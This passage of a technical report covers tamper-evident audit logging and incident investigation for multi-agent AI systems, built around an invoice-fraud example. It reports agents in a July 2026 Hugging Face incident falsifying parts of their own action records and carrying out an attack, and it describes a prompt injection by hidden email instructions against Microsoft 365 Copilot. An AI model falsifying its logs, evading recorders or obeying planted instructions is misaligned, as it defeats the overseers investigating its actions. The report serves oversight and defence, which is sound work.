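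### How a trace identifier travels

The four agents' entries are much easier to connect if they share a trace identifier. Trace Context, a W3C standard, defines a header called "traceparent" that software adds to a web request. The payment agent's request might carry this one:

```
traceparent: 00-7f3a91c45be2480d9a6617c2e05db834-51c8e07a2f9b4d63-01
```

The first two digits give the version of the format. The next 32 identify the run, and the 16 after them identify the operation that made the request. The last two are flags, which can indicate that the sender may have recorded its part of the trace. Each program passes on the 32-digit number unchanged and replaces the 16-digit one with the identifier of its own operation, so an investigator can trace each operation back to the one that called it.

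Ordinary software has to carry this header outside the text the model reads and writes, because a model may drop the identifier when it shortens a message.

Trace Context identifies operations, not people. Kühlewind and Birkholz think it could be a basis for auditing agents, but would need to be extended. They suggest extra headers for the acting agent, the person it acts for, the chain of delegation and a reference to the permissions in force.

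### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides common formats for monitoring software. It calls the record of one operation a span. Each span has a start time, an end time, a trace identifier and usually the identifier of the operation that caused it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardise field names so that tools from different vendors can read each other's records.

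The conventions have fields for the agent's identifier, name and version. They also have separate fields for the model the agent requested and the model that answered, which may differ if a gateway redirects calls. But a span must include the agent's version only if the application supplies it, and recording the model's instructions and messages is optional. A company could therefore follow the conventions without keeping the email's text or the version of the document reader. The fields for creating an agent don't include one for the person who authorised the task, so the company would have to add its own.

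The conventions are still changing. In May 2026, Greptime (2026), which makes a database for monitoring data, reported that the conventions were in "Development" status, with no public date for a stable version. One recent release had renamed the field for the model's provider, so a search using the old name would miss newer entries. In June the project moved the conventions to a separate repository, as OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice confirms. Wang found no official release there by 21 August.

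The company can still use OpenTelemetry, but it should record which version of the conventions each entry follows and keep a table of renamed fields. OpenTelemetry also has conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. Under these conventions, the agent passes the W3C identifier to the tool if the software at both ends supports them.

### Where the identifier gets lost

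Suppose the orchestrator puts approved invoices on a queue and the payment agent collects them ten minutes later. The original web request has ended by then, and its header is lost unless the software copied it into the queued message. If the payment agent collects a batch of invoices from three runs, a single parent identifier can't represent all three, so each invoice needs its own link to the run it came from.

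If the bank doesn't reply in time and the payment agent tries again, the software should keep the same trace identifier for the second attempt but assign it a new event identifier and an attempt number. Starting a new trace would make the second attempt look like an unrelated payment, while reusing every identifier would make the two attempts look like one.

When a trace reaches another firm, that firm may delete the header or start a new trace, which the W3C standard permits. The sender may also have reasons to remove the header. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that trace information can reveal how large a workflow is, how it is organised and who took part earlier. They suggest encrypting the identifier so that only an auditor can read it, or using a different identifier for each outside service.

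If the company uses separate identifiers, it has to record which run each one belongs to. For a euro bank transfer, it could also put the identifier in the payment's end-to-end reference, which has room for 35 characters. The bank's records would then contain the identifier even if the bank ignored the web header.

Small losses add up over a chain. The invoice run has five handoffs: from the manager to the orchestrator, from the orchestrator to each of the other three agents, and from the payment agent to the bank. If each handoff keeps the identifier 98% of the time, and losses are independent, the share of complete chains is:

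0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.904, or about 90%

At 10,000 invoices a day, with one chain per invoice, about 960 chains would be broken every day. To keep 99% of chains complete, each handoff would have to work about 99.8% of the time. Real losses are rarely independent, because one badly configured queue may drop every identifier while the other handoffs work. The company should therefore measure each handoff separately.

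The tool gateway can refuse any payment that lacks a trace identifier. It should also check that the identifier belongs to a run that a person started, because a retry that begins a new trace has a valid-looking identifier too. A lost link then delays the payment, which somebody will probably notice, instead of letting an untraceable payment through.

### The fields of a decision record

An agent run produces many routine events, such as opening a file, but only consequential choices need a full decision record. In the invoice run, these are the checker's "match", the orchestrator's selection of invoices, and the payment. No single capture point has all the information needed for the payment record.

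| Fields | Content | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Event, trace and parent | The decision's place in the run | Trace header |
| Time, phase and recorder | When the entry was written, whether before or after the action, and by which program | Tool gateway |
| Agent | Running copy, role, and versions of the model and instructions | Agent register and model gateway |
| Authority | Caller, person, token and state of the task | Token service and orchestrator |
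| Action | Operation and arguments | Tool gateway |
| Inputs, sources and confirmations | What the agent received, where each important value came from, and what confirmed it | Agents' programs |
| Check | The rule applied and its outcome | Tool gateway |
| Result | What the receiving system did | Bank's reply |

For the EUR 48,200 payment, the entry written before the action might look like this:

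```json
{
  "event_id": "evt-0038",
  "trace_id": "run-7731",
  "w3c_trace_id": "7f3a91c45be2480d9a6617c2e05db834",
  "parent_id": "evt-0036",
  "time": "2026-09-10T09:02:14.310Z",
  "phase": "before_action",
  "recorded_by": "tool-gateway-2",
  "agent": {
    "instance": "run-7731/orchestrator-1/payment-3",
    "role": "payment-agent",
    "model": "model-a-2026-08-20",
    "instructions_version": "payment-v12"
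  },
  "authority": {
    "caller": "run-7731/orchestrator-1",
    "person": "finance-manager-017",
    "token": "token-5526",
    "task_state": "active"
  },
  "action": {
    "operation": "payments.create",
    "amount": "48200.00",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "account": "ending 7714"
  },
  "inputs": ["message-0031"],
  "sources": {
    "amount": "email-20931",
    "account": "email-20931"
  },
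  "confirmations": {
    "amount": "order-5580",
    "account": null
  },
  "check": {
    "rule": "payment-limits-v4",
    "result": "allowed"
  }
}
```

After the bank replies, the gateway adds a second entry:

```json
{
  "event_id": "evt-0039",
  "trace_id": "run-7731",
  "parent_id": "evt-0038",
  "time": "2026-09-10T09:02:15.200Z",
  "phase": "after_action",
  "recorded_by": "tool-gateway-2",
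  "result": "accepted",
  "bank_reference": "bank-99182"
}
```

The record has two names for the run because the company's label, "run-7731", doesn't fit the W3C format. The record shows only the end of the account number, but an investigator with the right access can find the rest in the stored email.

The gateway receives the "sources" field from the agents' programs, so the field may be wrong. The gateway can check it by searching the stored email for the account number. If the number isn't there, either the source is wrong or something changed the number on the way.

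### Two proposed standards

The IETF has two proposals that a company could use as a starting point. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* specifies a log format with 12 required fields and seven types of action, such as a tool call or a delegation. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture is about how records from several parties fit together. It proposes four types of record:

- interaction records, for prompts, answers and approvals
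- action records, for what happened at a tool or service
- delegation records, for authority that one party gives another
- authorisation transition records, for changes in permission, such as an approval, a narrower limit or a cancellation.

The transition records would be particularly useful when a token remains valid after the task it was meant for has ended. An investigator could replay the records in sequence to establish what permission was in force at 09:02, even if the manager cancelled the task at 09:03.

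| | *Agent Audit Trail* | Agent auditing architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 19 August 2026 | 7 September 2026 |
| Expires | 19 February 2027 | 11 March 2027 |
| Maturity of the fields | Detailed rules for each field | Examples with placeholder names |
| Link between agents | A separate session for each agent, connected through delegation records | One trace identifier for the whole run |
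| Person whose authority the agent used | No dedicated field | Named in the example action record |
| Inputs | Only hashes in the log | Hashes preferred for tool results |
| Source of each value | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |

For the invoice payment, the *Agent Audit Trail* would give good evidence of the order of events. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, which helps reveal later changes. But the payment's arguments would appear only as a hash, so an investigator could not read the account number in the log. Sharif allows companies to keep the original data in a separate system, and an investigation like this one would need that data.

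The links between agents are also incomplete. Sharif requires agents that work in parallel to use separate sessions and the delegation record to refer to the new session, but the fields listed for a delegation don't include a session identifier. Two companies could fill this gap differently and be unable to join their logs.

The architecture handles the link and the manager's name better, but its example action record contains only the type of call, the target and the operation. It leaves out the amount, the account number and the email they came from. Kühlewind and Birkholz also acknowledge that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if everyone involved colludes.

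Both drafts are active, but neither is an IETF standard, and the IETF lists Sharif's as an individual submission. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind, Birkholz and Dingle asked the IETF for a session aimed at forming a working group on auditing agents. Kühlewind (2026) filed the request in May, and the IETF declined it on 6 July. Work on the architecture has continued without a working group, with an update in September.

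A company should be sceptical of a vendor that presents support for either draft as proof of legal compliance. Sharif's draft still gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duties. Its compliance checklist also presents the fields for remote biometric identification as if they applied to every high-risk system.

For now, the best approach is probably to combine the two. The company can take the shared trace identifier and the person's name from the architecture, take the before-and-after labels and the recorder's name from the *Agent Audit Trail*, and add its own fields for sources and confirmations. Documenting what each field means will let it convert the log if one of the drafts becomes a standard.

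### How much data the log produces

Suppose a larger company processes 10,000 invoices a day, and each invoice produces 40 events of 6 KB:

10,000 × 40 × 6 KB = 2,400,000 KB, or 2.4 GB a day

Over 183 days, this comes to about 440 GB, which fits on one ordinary disk. Even with several backup copies, storage space is a weak reason for this company to leave events out. Making the log quick to search may cost more than storing it, and monitoring services often charge by the amount of data they receive.

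Sharif's records are smaller, roughly 0.5 to 2 KB each, because they contain hashes instead of content. At 2 KB, the same events would take up about 146 GB in six months. Sharif also expects compression to shrink archived logs to between a fifth and a tenth of their size. At that rate, the 440 GB would become 44 to 88 GB, but hashes and encrypted data compress much less than text.

These figures leave out the original documents. If every invoice is a 200 KB file, and the company stores each file once and refers to it from the log, the files add another 2 GB a day and almost double the total. Sharif's format requires large files to be stored outside the log anyway, because software that checks the records must reject any record over 256 KB.

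### How much logging slows the agents

Sharif gives these times for protecting a record, measured on unspecified "commodity hardware":

| Operation | Time per record |
|---|---|
| Put the record into a standard form | About 0.1 ms |
| Calculate its hash | About 0.01 ms |
| Sign it | 1–2 ms |
| Get a timestamp from an outside authority | 50–200 ms |

At 2 ms a record, signing all 40 events would add 80 ms to each invoice if the agents had to wait for each signature. At 10,000 invoices a day, that is about 13 minutes of processing, spread over all the agents. Getting an outside timestamp for every event would add 2 to 8 seconds per invoice, so Sharif recommends requesting timestamps for batches of records.

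These figures come from the format's own author and don't include the time needed to capture events, send them to the log store or pass calls through a gateway. A company can measure that time by processing the same batch of invoices with logging on and off, ideally at the busiest time of day. It can keep the delay small by making the agents wait only for records of payments and other consequential actions, and writing the rest in the background, but a crash may then destroy the last few background entries.

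### Why sampling fails here

Companies that monitor ordinary software often keep only a sample of the traces, perhaps one in ten. A sample gives a good estimate of averages, such as a website's speed or failure rate. But the invoice investigator needs the trace of one particular payment, and a 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing it.

The result is even worse if each program samples independently. If five programs each keep a random tenth of their entries, all five parts of a run are kept in only one case in 100,000. The flags in the W3C header can prevent this by letting every program keep or drop the same runs as the first, but nine runs in ten are then missing completely.

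Some monitoring tools wait until a run has finished and then keep it if it was slow or failed. The run that made the EUR 48,200 payment was neither, so this rule would not have kept it. OpenTelemetry lists fields that may help a tool decide which agent-creation spans to keep: the operation, the model, its provider and the server. None of them would distinguish a payment to a new account from any other payment.

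Sampling also makes it impossible to conclude from a missing entry that something didn't happen. If the log has no record of an agent reading the supplier file, the software may have discarded that record.

### Full or tiered logging

Full logging keeps every event and its content for the whole retention period. Tiered logging keeps a short record of every event but stores the content only for riskier actions. Unlike sampling, tiered logging leaves no gaps in the sequence of events.

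With tiered logging, the risk may become apparent too late. When the document reader opened the email, nothing had yet marked the invoice as risky, and the payment to a new account came several steps later. If the software had already discarded the email's text, a detailed record of the payment would not recover it. The company therefore has to keep all content for a while and decide later what to delete.

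For example, it could keep everything for 60 days. After that, it could keep the full content for the 5% of invoices that involved a new account or an unusually large amount, and reduce the events of the other 95% to 1 KB each. Once this has run for six months, the three approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Log size | Could an investigator reconstruct the EUR 48,200 payment after three weeks? | After five months? |
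|---|---|---|---|
| Full logging | About 440 GB | Yes | Yes |
| Tiered logging | About 205 GB | Yes | Yes, because the account was new |
| A random 10% of runs | About 44 GB | One chance in ten | One chance in ten |

Tiered logging would fail for an error the company had not anticipated. If an agent paid a familiar supplier twice for the same goods and an auditor found out five months later, the short records would show both payments but not the documents that led to them.

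At this volume, saving 235 GB hardly justifies that risk, so full logging is the better choice for payments unless the content is too sensitive to keep. Tiered logging makes more sense for a company with a hundred times as many events, or for agents that mostly read and summarise. A company that uses tiered logging should still keep the short record of every event, and review its list of risky actions whenever an investigation needs content that the system has deleted.

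## Protecting the records, and limiting the personal data in them

With full logging, an investigator could reconstruct the EUR 48,200 payment after five months, provided nobody had changed the log. An employee who misconfigured the checker, or a vendor facing a claim, might gain from editing a single entry. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such an edit but doesn't prevent it. The log also contains personal data that the company isn't allowed to keep forever, so it needs a way to delete that data without making the log look falsified.

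### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the record before it. Sharif gives this formula in the March version of the *Agent Audit Trail*:

```
prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N-1))))
```

JCS puts the record into a standard form, so that two programs that order the fields differently still get the same hash. SHA-256 turns the result into 32 bytes, and "hex" writes those bytes as 64 characters. Three consecutive records from the invoice run might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

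| Record | Content | Hash of the previous record | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| evt-0037 | Token service issues token-5526 | 5b0e | 91c4 |
| evt-0038 | Payment about to start, account confirmation empty | 91c4 | d27a |
| evt-0039 | Bank accepts the payment | d27a | 3f68 |

Suppose someone later edits evt-0038 so that the confirmation field contains "phone call". An investigator's software then checks the chain:

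1. It hashes evt-0037 and gets 91c4, which matches the value stored in evt-0038.
2. It hashes the edited evt-0038 and gets 08be. But evt-0039 still contains d27a, so the check fails.

Removing evt-0038, or inserting a new record next to it, would also break the chain. The failed check doesn't show what the original text was or who changed it. A crash or a faulty disk can also break the chain, so a break is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove fraud.

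The last record is the weak point, because no later record contains its hash. If evt-0039 were the end of the log, someone could edit or delete it without breaking the hash chain. Sharif's format ends each session with a closing record that contains the number of records and a hash calculated from all the earlier links. But if someone deletes the closing record along with the last few records before it, the log looks as if the agent had crashed.

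### Merkle trees

A chain makes it awkward for the company to prove to an outsider, such as the supplier's lawyer, that one record belongs to the log. The company's 10,000 invoices a day produce 400,000 records. To follow the chain from an early record to the last hash of the day, the lawyer would need almost all of them, including records about other suppliers.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, the root. For eight records, with H as the hash function and h1 to h8 as the hashes of the records, the calculation is:

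```
h12   = H(h1, h2)      h34   = H(h3, h4)
h56   = H(h5, h6)      h78   = H(h7, h8)
h1234 = H(h12, h34)    h5678 = H(h56, h78)
root  = H(h1234, h5678)
```

To prove that the third record is in the log, the company gives the lawyer that record and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The lawyer hashes the record to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h34 with h12 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678 to get the root. If the result matches a root that the lawyer already trusts, the record was in the log.

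Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 400,000 records needs a proof of up to 19 hashes, because 400,000 is between 2^18 (262,144) and 2^19 (524,288). At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is at most 608 bytes, compared with 2.4 GB for the day's full records.

The company can use both methods, linking records in a chain as they arrive and building a tree from them at regular intervals.

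### Missing and false entries

Neither method reveals an event that no program logged. If a payment bypassed the gateway, every hash in the gateway's log would still be correct. The bank's list of payments would reveal the omission, but most events inside a run have no outside record to check against.

The methods also don't ensure that an entry is true. If the document reader's program wrongly reported that the account number came from the supplier file, the chain would preserve the mistake. A company could also write an entry on Friday about a payment it made on Monday, and the hash would protect the late entry just as well.

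The operator of the log can also edit a record and rebuild the chain by recalculating the hash of that record and every later one. The rebuilt chain passes every check. At Sharif's speed of about 0.11 ms per record, this takes 44 seconds for a day's 400,000 records and about 15 minutes for three weeks' worth. Signing each record slows this down but doesn't stop an operator who also holds the signing key.

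### Lodging a digest outside

The remedy is to regularly give a digest of the log to someone the operator doesn't control. The digest can be the latest hash in the chain or the root of the tree, and is only 32 bytes long. If the operator edits the payment record in October, the recomputed digest won't match the one the outsider has held since 10 September.

More frequent digests leave less time to rewrite a record unnoticed. With one digest at midnight, someone would have almost 15 hours after the 09:02 payment to change the record, whereas hourly digests would leave them 58 minutes. Hourly digests also narrow the search for a change to about 16,700 records on average.

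A customer is the simplest choice of outsider to hold the digests. If a vendor ran the four agents and their log for the company, the company could store the vendor's digests itself. The company would have good reason to keep them safe. But the vendor might later claim that the company had made one up, so the vendor should sign every digest it sends.

A timestamping service signs the digest together with the time, which proves that the digest existed by then. The service has no stake in a later dispute, but it typically doesn't check whether a company is submitting two versions of the same log. A dishonest company could get timestamps for both an accurate log and a doctored one, and later produce whichever suited it.

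A transparency log makes this harder because its entries are open to inspection. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe a general design known as SCITT, which the IETF published as a proposed standard in June. For the invoice log, it would work like this:

1. The company signs a statement containing the digest. The service doesn't need to see the log itself.
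2. The service checks the signature and applies its registration rules, which are themselves entries in the register.
3. It adds the statement to a register that only allows additions.
4. It returns a signed receipt with an inclusion proof.

A bank or an insurer can verify the receipt without contacting the service if it has the service's public key. Anyone with access to the register can check that it is consistent and look through all of a company's entries, so they could spot two digests for the same hour.

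The service may itself be dishonest or compromised, so Birkholz and colleagues allow a company to register the same statement with several services. They acknowledge that a company can submit only some of its statements, or submit false ones. Their document covers software supply chains. Other fields can use the design, but a company and its service would have to agree on a format for agent logs.

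| Outside holder | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | A copy held by someone with a reason to keep it | The parties may dispute which digest is genuine |
| Timestamping service | Independent proof of the latest possible date | A company can timestamp two versions |
| Transparency log | A shared register in which others can find conflicting versions | More work to set up, and someone has to check the register |

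For a company that mainly wants to protect its own invoice log, hourly timestamps with a copy to its auditor are probably enough. A transparency log makes more sense for a vendor that runs agents for many customers, since each customer can check that the others have received the same digest.

### Keeping the recorder outside the agent's control

An outside digest can't reveal that an agent falsified an entry before anyone hashed it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident falsified small parts of the records of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. The program that records an agent's actions must therefore be outside that agent's control.

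The March version of Sharif's format doesn't ensure this. The agent produces its own records and can sign them with its own key. This signature makes it harder for others to alter a record, but it isn't evidence that the agent recorded its action honestly.

For payments, the tool gateway should write the record from the request it forwards, and sign it with a key that no agent can use. The agent should have no permission to change the gateway's settings, stop it or delete its records. The company also has to check whether an agent could control the gateway indirectly. For example, a coding agent that maintains the company's servers might be able to replace the gateway's software, even if it has no access to the log. For the same reason, the staff who run the agents should not also administer the log.

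The company still needs the entries that only an agent's own program can write, but it should treat them as claims to check. If the account number in such an entry differs from the one in the gateway's record, the gateway's record is better evidence of what the bank received.

### Personal data in an agent's log

The invoice log contains more personal data than one might expect. It identifies the finance manager and may show how quickly she approves payments. Its other personal data includes a self-employed supplier's bank details and a sick note that the document reader opened after an employee sent it to the accounts inbox by mistake.

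The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and to keep that data only as long as necessary. People can ask the company to erase their data, but it can refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

Minimum retention periods for logs can be reconciled with these rules. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, states in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that a company must erase personal data once the data has served its purpose and any legal retention period has expired. If a minimum period applies, the company keeps the log for that long and needs a separate reason to keep it longer.

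The invoice system is probably not high-risk, so the AI Act's six-month minimum would not apply, and the company has to justify its own retention period. It could look at how long suppliers usually take to report a missing payment. If almost all of them do so within four months, the company would struggle to justify keeping every email and prompt for five years. In a draft standard, Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems to allow for audits and investigations, but this recommendation is not a legal basis for keeping personal data.

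### Deleting a record without breaking the chain

A hash chain is meant to expose deletions, including lawful ones. Sharif proposes replacing the deleted record with a "tombstone" that keeps its identifier, time and link to the previous record, and gives the reason for the deletion. The hash stored in the next record won't match the tombstone, so the tombstone must also contain the original record's hash.

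This preserves the link, but an employee could use a fake erasure request to hide an embarrassing record. Someone who doesn't administer the log should therefore approve each tombstone. The original hash may still be personal data.

It is better to keep personal data out of the chain from the start. The EDPB recommends storing the data elsewhere and putting only proof that it exists on a blockchain, which is a hash-chained database shared by several participants. Part of the EDPB's guidance doesn't apply to a blockchain that a single organisation controls, but the EDPB considers the safeguards in it potentially useful for any blockchain that processes personal data. They should work equally well for a company's own log.

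The chained record of the payment could then be quite short:

```json
{
  "event_id": "evt-0038",
  "phase": "before_action",
  "operation": "payments.create",
  "content_ref": "content-88120",
  "content_hash": "b41f...",
  "prev_hash": "2e90..."
}
```

The separate entry "content-88120" would contain the manager's identifier, the account number and the reference to the email. If the company deletes that entry, the chain stays intact, because the short record has not changed.

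### Why a hash can still be personal data

If the "content_hash" field were a plain hash of an account number, anyone with a list of 2,000 suppliers could recover the number in about 20 ms, at the speed Sharif gives. Sharif's format has this weakness, because it uses plain hashes for an agent's inputs and outputs.

Adding a long random value, called a salt, before hashing makes this kind of guessing impractical for anyone who doesn't know the salt. The EDPB still classes a salted hash as personal data, and the company can link it to a person as long as it has the salt and the original data. Once the company deletes both, nobody should be able to make that link unless the salt has leaked or someone has broken the hash function.

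Each record needs its own salt, stored with the content. With a shared salt, the same content would always produce the same hash, so a reader could follow one supplier through the log. Deleting the shared salt would also make the other records impossible to check.

A digest may be personal data for the company but anonymous for an outsider that holds nothing else. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB*, a case that began when an EU body shared pseudonymised survey responses with the consultancy Deloitte, according to the law firm William Fry's briefing *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) describes guidelines that the EDPB drafted after the ruling, under which the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. A timestamping service that receives one root for thousands of records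 has no realistic way to identify anybody from it, so the root is probably anonymous for the service.

But the question is not settled. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the draft is open for comments until 30 October 2026. In *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the law firm Slaughter and May criticises the blockchain guidelines for not explaining when hashing or encryption might make data anonymous after the ruling. The company should treat its own hashes as personal data while it holds the originals.

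### Deletable keys and restricted access

While the company keeps the content itself, it can encrypt each document with a separate key. When the retention period ends, it deletes the key, which makes every copy of the document unreadable, including copies in old backups.

The EDPB notes that encrypted personal data is still personal data, and that deleting the key protects it only until someone breaks the encryption. Deleting the key also doesn't protect the data from anyone who has already copied the key. The company should therefore delete the encrypted documents too, wherever it can reach them.

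Deletable keys also put the investigation at risk, because the evidence is lost if the company loses a key by accident or an employee deletes it on purpose. The company needs a protected backup of its keys, and when it deletes a key, it must delete the backup copy too. It should require two people to approve an early deletion, and suspend all deletions for a run as soon as someone reports a problem with that run.

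Restricting access is simpler. The company keeps the content readable but lets only a few investigators open it, and logs each time they do. This reduces the number of people who can misuse the data, but it doesn't reduce the amount of data or satisfy a valid erasure request.

| Method | What an investigator can read | How deletion works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salted hash only | Nothing, but they can check a copy found elsewhere | The company deletes the salt and any original | Useless if no copy survives |
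| Encrypted content with its own key | The full content, while the key exists | The company deletes the key | Losing the key too early destroys evidence |
| Restricted access | The full content | The company has to delete the content separately | Authorised staff can still misuse it |

For the invoice system, the company should combine all three. The chain would contain salted hashes, a separate store would hold the encrypted documents, and only investigators could use the keys. When the supplier complained after three weeks, investigators could read the email and check it against the chain. After the retention period, the chain would still show that a payment was made at 09:02, but not who received it.

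### Regulators' advice on agents

The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) gives the most detailed advice on agent logs. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) describes logs as a "shadow memory" that can protect people by making an agent's actions traceable, but can also become excessive surveillance of its users. It recommends recording the information agents process, the sources they consult and the services they call, including inputs and outputs. It also recommends limiting user data in logs to what traceability and security require, replacing names with pseudonyms and setting expiry dates.

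These recommendations are compatible if the company separates its logs by purpose. The AEPD is particularly concerned about components that serve several tasks. If the company used the same model for invoices and job applications, a single model log would contain prompts from both, and anyone investigating a payment could read about the applicants. The AEPD therefore suggests that a shared component record only each request's source and type, and that the content be kept in a separate log for each task.

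Moving the content into the agents' own logs would make it less reliable as evidence. The model gateway can instead write each prompt directly to the log for the relevant task, without keeping its own copy. The prompts are then still recorded independently of the agents, and people investigating invoices don't see job applications.

The AEPD also expects companies to design their systems so that people can exercise their data protection rights over the logs. To answer a request for access or erasure, the company has to find every entry about the person who made it, which is difficult in a log organised by run. An index of names would help, but it would also be personal data and need the same protection.

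The UK's regulator, the ICO, has been more tentative. Its January 2026 *Tech futures* report on agents is expressly not guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* points out. The report stresses that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they use. It warns that agents may process more personal information than their task requires, and that their complexity may make it harder for people to exercise their rights.

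When a company corrects an entry, an investigator needs the original wording as well as the correction, but Slaughter and May note that the EDPB's blockchain guidelines sometimes require erasure instead of a later correction. If the company keeps the disputed statement in the separate store, it can add a correction or erase the statement without changing the chain.

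## Tracing a decision after something has gone wrong

The real supplier asks about its money on 1 October, three weeks after the EUR 48,200 payment. An investigator should start with the payment and work back along two paths, one through the data to the email and one through the grants to the finance manager. Starting with the manager's instruction would be slower, because that instruction led to every payment in the run. The investigator would also be tempted to assume the instruction covered this payment, which is one of the things to find out.

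### Preserving the records

Before reading anything closely, the investigator should make sure no more evidence disappears. The company has to suspend all deletion for the run, including deletion of encryption keys. It should copy anything that staff may change in the next few days, such as the supplier file, the agents' instructions and the gateway's rules. It should also ask the bank, the mail provider and the model vendor to keep their records, because their retention periods have been running for three weeks.

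Repairs can also destroy evidence. The company should suspend the payment agent and immediately ask the bank to recall the money. But an engineer who reconfigures the checker that afternoon may overwrite the settings that let the payment through, so someone has to copy those settings first.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend three groups of records that developers and deployers should keep for investigators:

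| Group | What to keep | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component | The email's text, the messages between agents, the payment instruction |
| System documentation and access | Exact versions, settings and change logs, and a way to run the same version again | The model and instructions that each agent used on 10 September |
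| Tool information | Attempted actions, replies, errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after | The supplier file as it stood that day, and the bank's reply |

They suggest that the company keep records for a limited time by default, extend that time when an incident needs investigating, and set longer periods for agents that do risky work, such as helping with financial decisions. According to their paper, in 2025 Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days. If the invoice company relied on a vendor with that policy, it would have nine days left on 1 October to secure the vendor's copy. Some customers have agreements under which the vendor stores nothing, so they have to keep the records themselves.

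### Walking back from the payment

With the records safe, the investigator can follow these steps:

1. **Identify the harmful action.** The bank's list of payments gives the time, amount, account and reference, "bank-99182". It is a better starting point than the agents' logs because the company's own software did not write it.
2. **Find the agent.** The same reference appears in the gateway's entry for the bank's reply, which leads to the entry written before the payment. That entry names the running copy of the payment agent. The investigator should check whether anyone else could have used the same credential.
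3. **Follow the data.** The investigator traces the account number back through the agents' messages to the email, and at each handover compares what the sender wrote with what the recipient received.
4. **Follow the grant.** The payment agent's token leads to the orchestrator and then to the finance manager. The investigator compares the token's limits with the manager's exact words, and checks that the task was still active at 09:02.
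5. **Mark every break.** Where a record is missing or two records conflict, the investigator notes the break and what evidence could close it.
6. **Search forward.** Other payments may have gone to the same account, and other invoices may have passed through the checker with the same fault.

Suppose the checker's program crashed that morning and lost its entries. The result might look like this:

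| Link | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bank payment to payment agent | The gateway's and the bank's records agree | Confirmed by two organisations |
| Account number to email | The number appears in the stored email and in each later message | Confirmed by the company's records |
| "Match" result to purchase order | The orchestrator recorded that the checker had reported a match | Break: no record of what the checker compared |
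| Payment agent to finance manager | The token service logged both grants | Confirmed by the company's records |
| Manager's instruction to payment into a new account | The instruction does not mention accounts | Chain intact, permission disputed |

Filling the break with the common knowledge that the checker doesn't compare account numbers would be a guess, because someone may have changed its settings since September. The investigator can close the break with a dated copy of the settings, or leave it open and say so in the report. The last row is a dispute about what the instruction meant, which can't be settled from logs.

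### Three kinds of cause

Once the path is clear, the investigator can ask why the payment happened. Ezell and colleagues borrow an approach from aviation, where investigators examine supervision and the organisation as well as the pilot's error. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

System factors are present before the task starts. They include training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions and the software around the model. In the invoice example, nobody had configured the checker to compare accounts. Contextual factors come from the specific task, its tools and its information. In the same example, they included the fraudulent email and an instruction that did not mention new accounts. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. For example, the document reader may have noticed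 that the account was new but not treated this as a warning.

The cognitive error is closest to the harm, but Ezell and colleagues see it as a result of the other two. An investigator who stopped at the cognitive error might conclude that the document reader made a mistake and replace its model. The next model could make the same mistake if the checker still ignored account numbers. "Cognitive" is only a label for behaviour and does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

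The three groups overlap, and one incident can have causes in all of them, so they are more useful for finding what to fix than for dividing blame. They are also fairly untested. Ezell and colleagues apply them to one case, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers had shown that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request, or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning.

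Rerunning a step can help test a suspected cause. The company needs the same model version and settings, and a copy of the system that can't make real payments. One rerun proves little, because a model may respond differently to the same input. But if the payment agent paid in 19 of 20 reruns with the original message, and in only 2 of 20 when the message warned that the account was new, the missing warning very probably mattered.

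### Hugging Face: matching the records of two companies

OpenAI's agents were responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but the company took a week to make the connection. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the incident had affected its data.

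An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to examine unusual activity by its agents. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. While investigating, Hugging Face had also found that storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

The match is strong evidence because the two companies had collected the details separately. Finding it might have taken much longer if OpenAI staff had deleted the files during the clean-up instead of keeping them.

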